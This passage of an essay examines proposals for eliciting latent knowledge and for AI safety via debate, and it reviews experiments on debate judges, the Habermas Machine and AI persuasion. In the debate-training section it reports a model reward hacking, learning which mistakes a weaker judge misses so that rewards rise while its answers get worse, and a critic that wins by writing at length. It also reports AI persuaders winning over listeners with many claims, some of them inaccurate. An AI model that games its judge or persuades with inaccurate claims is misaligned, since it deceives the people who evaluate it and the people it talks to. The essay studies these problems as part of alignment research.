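Someone could also corrupt the chain on purpose. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows a person a ten-second advertisement. Five years later the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing along the way would have looked wrong to them. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of those versions would dislike the paperclip plan, so the AI could discount the one who likes it.

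But the majority is sometimes wrong. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most versions of a person would end up mad, and the AI would discount the sane ones. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions like those in which humans evolved. To apply this rule, the AI has to know which conditions matter for good judgement, so the circularity dilemma returns.

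### Perfect inference from human beliefs

Demski's Proposal 2.2, in *ELK Thought Dump*, applies idealized judgement to facts. Let P_H stand for the probabilities that someone would assign if they started from human beliefs and reasoned perfectly. Let E be a complete record of the predictor's computation, including its camera data. The reporter answers a question X with

P_H(X | E),

the probability of X given that record.

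Suppose people who had seen only the video would give a theft a probability of 0.05. The record also contains a certain pattern of activations. Someone who reasoned perfectly about how such networks develop would expect this pattern in 90 per cent of thefts and in 1 per cent of other cases. Then:

P_H(theft | E) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

The reporter would warn of a theft even though the video looked fine. But the figures of 90 and 1 per cent depend on people being able to work out how the network represents thefts, which is the problem ELK is supposed to solve. Demski calls the proposal "a bit absurd" because it amounts to giving people a great deal of help and asking them to examine the predictor and see what they can figure out.

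He nevertheless argues that no reporter could be better, in the following sense:

1. Suppose people would expect some other reporter to do better, even after thinking about it for as long as they liked.
2. Perfect inference would then take that reporter's advice into account, so the proposed reporter would already use it.
3. A reporter that does better in fact must therefore be one that people would not expect to do better, however long they thought.
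4. So people could never rationally trust it. As far as they could tell, it would just be "getting lucky".

The second step is sound if "better" means more accurate by the reasoner's own estimate. Suppose the penalty for an answer is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if there was a theft and 0 if there wasn't. Someone whose probability of theft is 0.83 expects a penalty of about 0.14 if she answers 0.83 and 0.17 if she answers 1. She always expects to do best by giving her own probability. But that probability may rest on a false belief. If the pattern actually appears in half of the cases without a theft, the correct probability is about 0.09, and she will raise many false alarms even though her reasoning is perfect.

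The last step of the argument fails to distinguish reasoning about the network from testing its reports. Suppose a rival reporter announces 50 thefts, and guards check the stones and find that all 50 are fakes. People would then have a good reason to trust the rival, even if no amount of thought about the network had favoured it. Demski could add the guards' results to what the perfect reasoner knows, and the reasoner would then trust the rival too. But the argument would no longer show that examining the computation is enough, only that nobody can rationally trust a reporter against all the available evidence, which few people would dispute. In practice, the guards can check only the thefts they are able to detect, and a reporter that is right about those might be wrong about the rest.

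Where the argument holds, it limits what people can trust, not what is true. If a reporter answers that the diamond is gone and is right only by luck, the answer is still correct. Demski grants that his proposal offers little reassurance to anyone who distrusts human reasoning.

Perfect reasoning could also reveal more than ELK requires, which is only the predictor's latent knowledge. A perfect reasoner might work out consequences from the plan and the camera data alone that the predictor never computed. Demski raises this difficulty for a more general version of the proposal and does not see how to specify the right amount of reasoning.

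### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue with each other in short statements. The judge need only be an ordinary person, who decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Proving that a chess move wins could mean listing an answer to every possible reply, which would be far more than anyone could read. In a debate, the opponent names the one reply that they think refutes the move, the first debater answers it, and the judge follows a single line of play. With perfect debaters, a judge of limited ability could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Without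 a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when competing agents chose the pixels.

Debate, like Habermas's discourse, relies on challenges to defeat bad arguments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier for an agent than lying, and asks whether this holds when statements are hard to check.

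The mathematical versions also treat human judgement as given. The model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) represents human judgement as an "oracle" that the debaters and the judge can consult. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work that treats such judgements as "defining what is correct". A theorem of this kind can show that debate leads to the answer implied by people's judgements on small points. If people would wrongly judge that a camera was reliable, the resulting wrong answer would count as correct under the theorem.

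Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether judges reach correct answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the latest large one, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose scientific topics that few of them would know, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another for a false one. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the false one.

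| Judge and procedure | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41 | 58 |
| One person, single adviser | 51 | 49 |
| Group of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |

Debate clearly helped people, but a single judge remained far from reliable, since a coin toss would get 50 per cent right. Letting people talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the talk and 62 per cent after it. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

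Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges and told some to hold the true belief about a topic and others the false one. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority.

In panels of seven copies of the same model that did not have to reach consensus, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong answers only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The instructions may have made some judges less likely than others to change their answers, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Similar judges agreed largely because the minority deferred to the majority, and their agreement was poor evidence that an answer was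 true.

Debate also seems to help simply by giving the judge an independent criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticized them before a weaker judge. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic recognized wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarizing them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided most of the benefit.

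Judging is harder during training, because the model can learn which mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as the judge, accepted its solutions. The rewards kept rising while the answers got worse. When they also trained the model to criticize solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when a program rewarded correct answers directly.

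This worked only when the criticisms had a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain its objections. In Habermas's ideal discussion everyone is free to raise any objection, but a judge who mistakes long arguments for strong ones may do better if the debaters have less freedom.

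### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings in a simulated election.
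4. People rank the leading drafts and write private criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, and people rank those too.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and a cash incentive but were not professionals. To measure agreement, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not grow when people only read one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of about 36 per cent in the revised statements, so the machine did not simply repeat the majority's view.

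None of this is evidence that a statement is true, and Tessler and colleagues do not claim it is. The machine does not check facts, and they warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind people's opinions and focused on combining those opinions fairly.

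Endorsement is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to endorse it when it is true. Suppose the villagers of 1700 would endorse "The well is safe" with a probability of 0.95 whether or not the water contained arsenic. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.7 should still give it 0.7 after learning of their endorsement. If the villagers had an arsenic test that reduced their probability of endorsing the claim when it was false to 0.1, that person should raise the probability to about 0.96. The increase is due to the test, since the machine would search for a popular statement in the same way in both cases.

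People may also endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. For example, everyone could endorse "Most of us think the water is safe, but some want a test", but their agreement wouldn't show whether the water is safe.

Most of the study's questions were about policy, and Habermas continued to think idealized agreement was the right standard for those. But the participants never questioned one another directly, and people outside the group had no say, even if a policy would affect them. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people offers somewhat better evidence. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused these shifts. However, the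 assembly heard no expert testimony, so any factual mistakes the groups shared would probably have gone uncorrected.

### Does the better argument win?

Discussion leads towards truth only if good arguments tend to persuade people more than bad ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

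Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits on length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

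Thirty-seven relevant facts may well make a better case than twelve, and someone who finds them more convincing may be responding reasonably, so this does not yet show that people ignore the quality of arguments. The results on accuracy are more troubling. Across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

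These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make true or false claims. Still, they suggest that listeners could not tell which claims they should believe. Habermas could answer that a conversation of about 14 minutes with a stranger is far from ideal, and that the two sides do not have an equal voice when one writes five times as much as the other. Slowing the AI down made the exchange more equal and removed the AI's advantage over human experts, but equal speaking time does not help listeners recognize false statistics.

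The changes in opinion also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decline could be explained by inquiry correcting the errors, as a follower of Peirce might hope, or by forgetting, which would weaken the effect of true claims along with false ones.

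The persuaders in these experiments had no opponent. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look up a false statistic and tell the listener it is false. This may be why the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues learned from two opposed debaters but not from a single adviser. The Habermas Machine has no such opponent, and a delegate choosing her successor would have one only if somebody arranged it.
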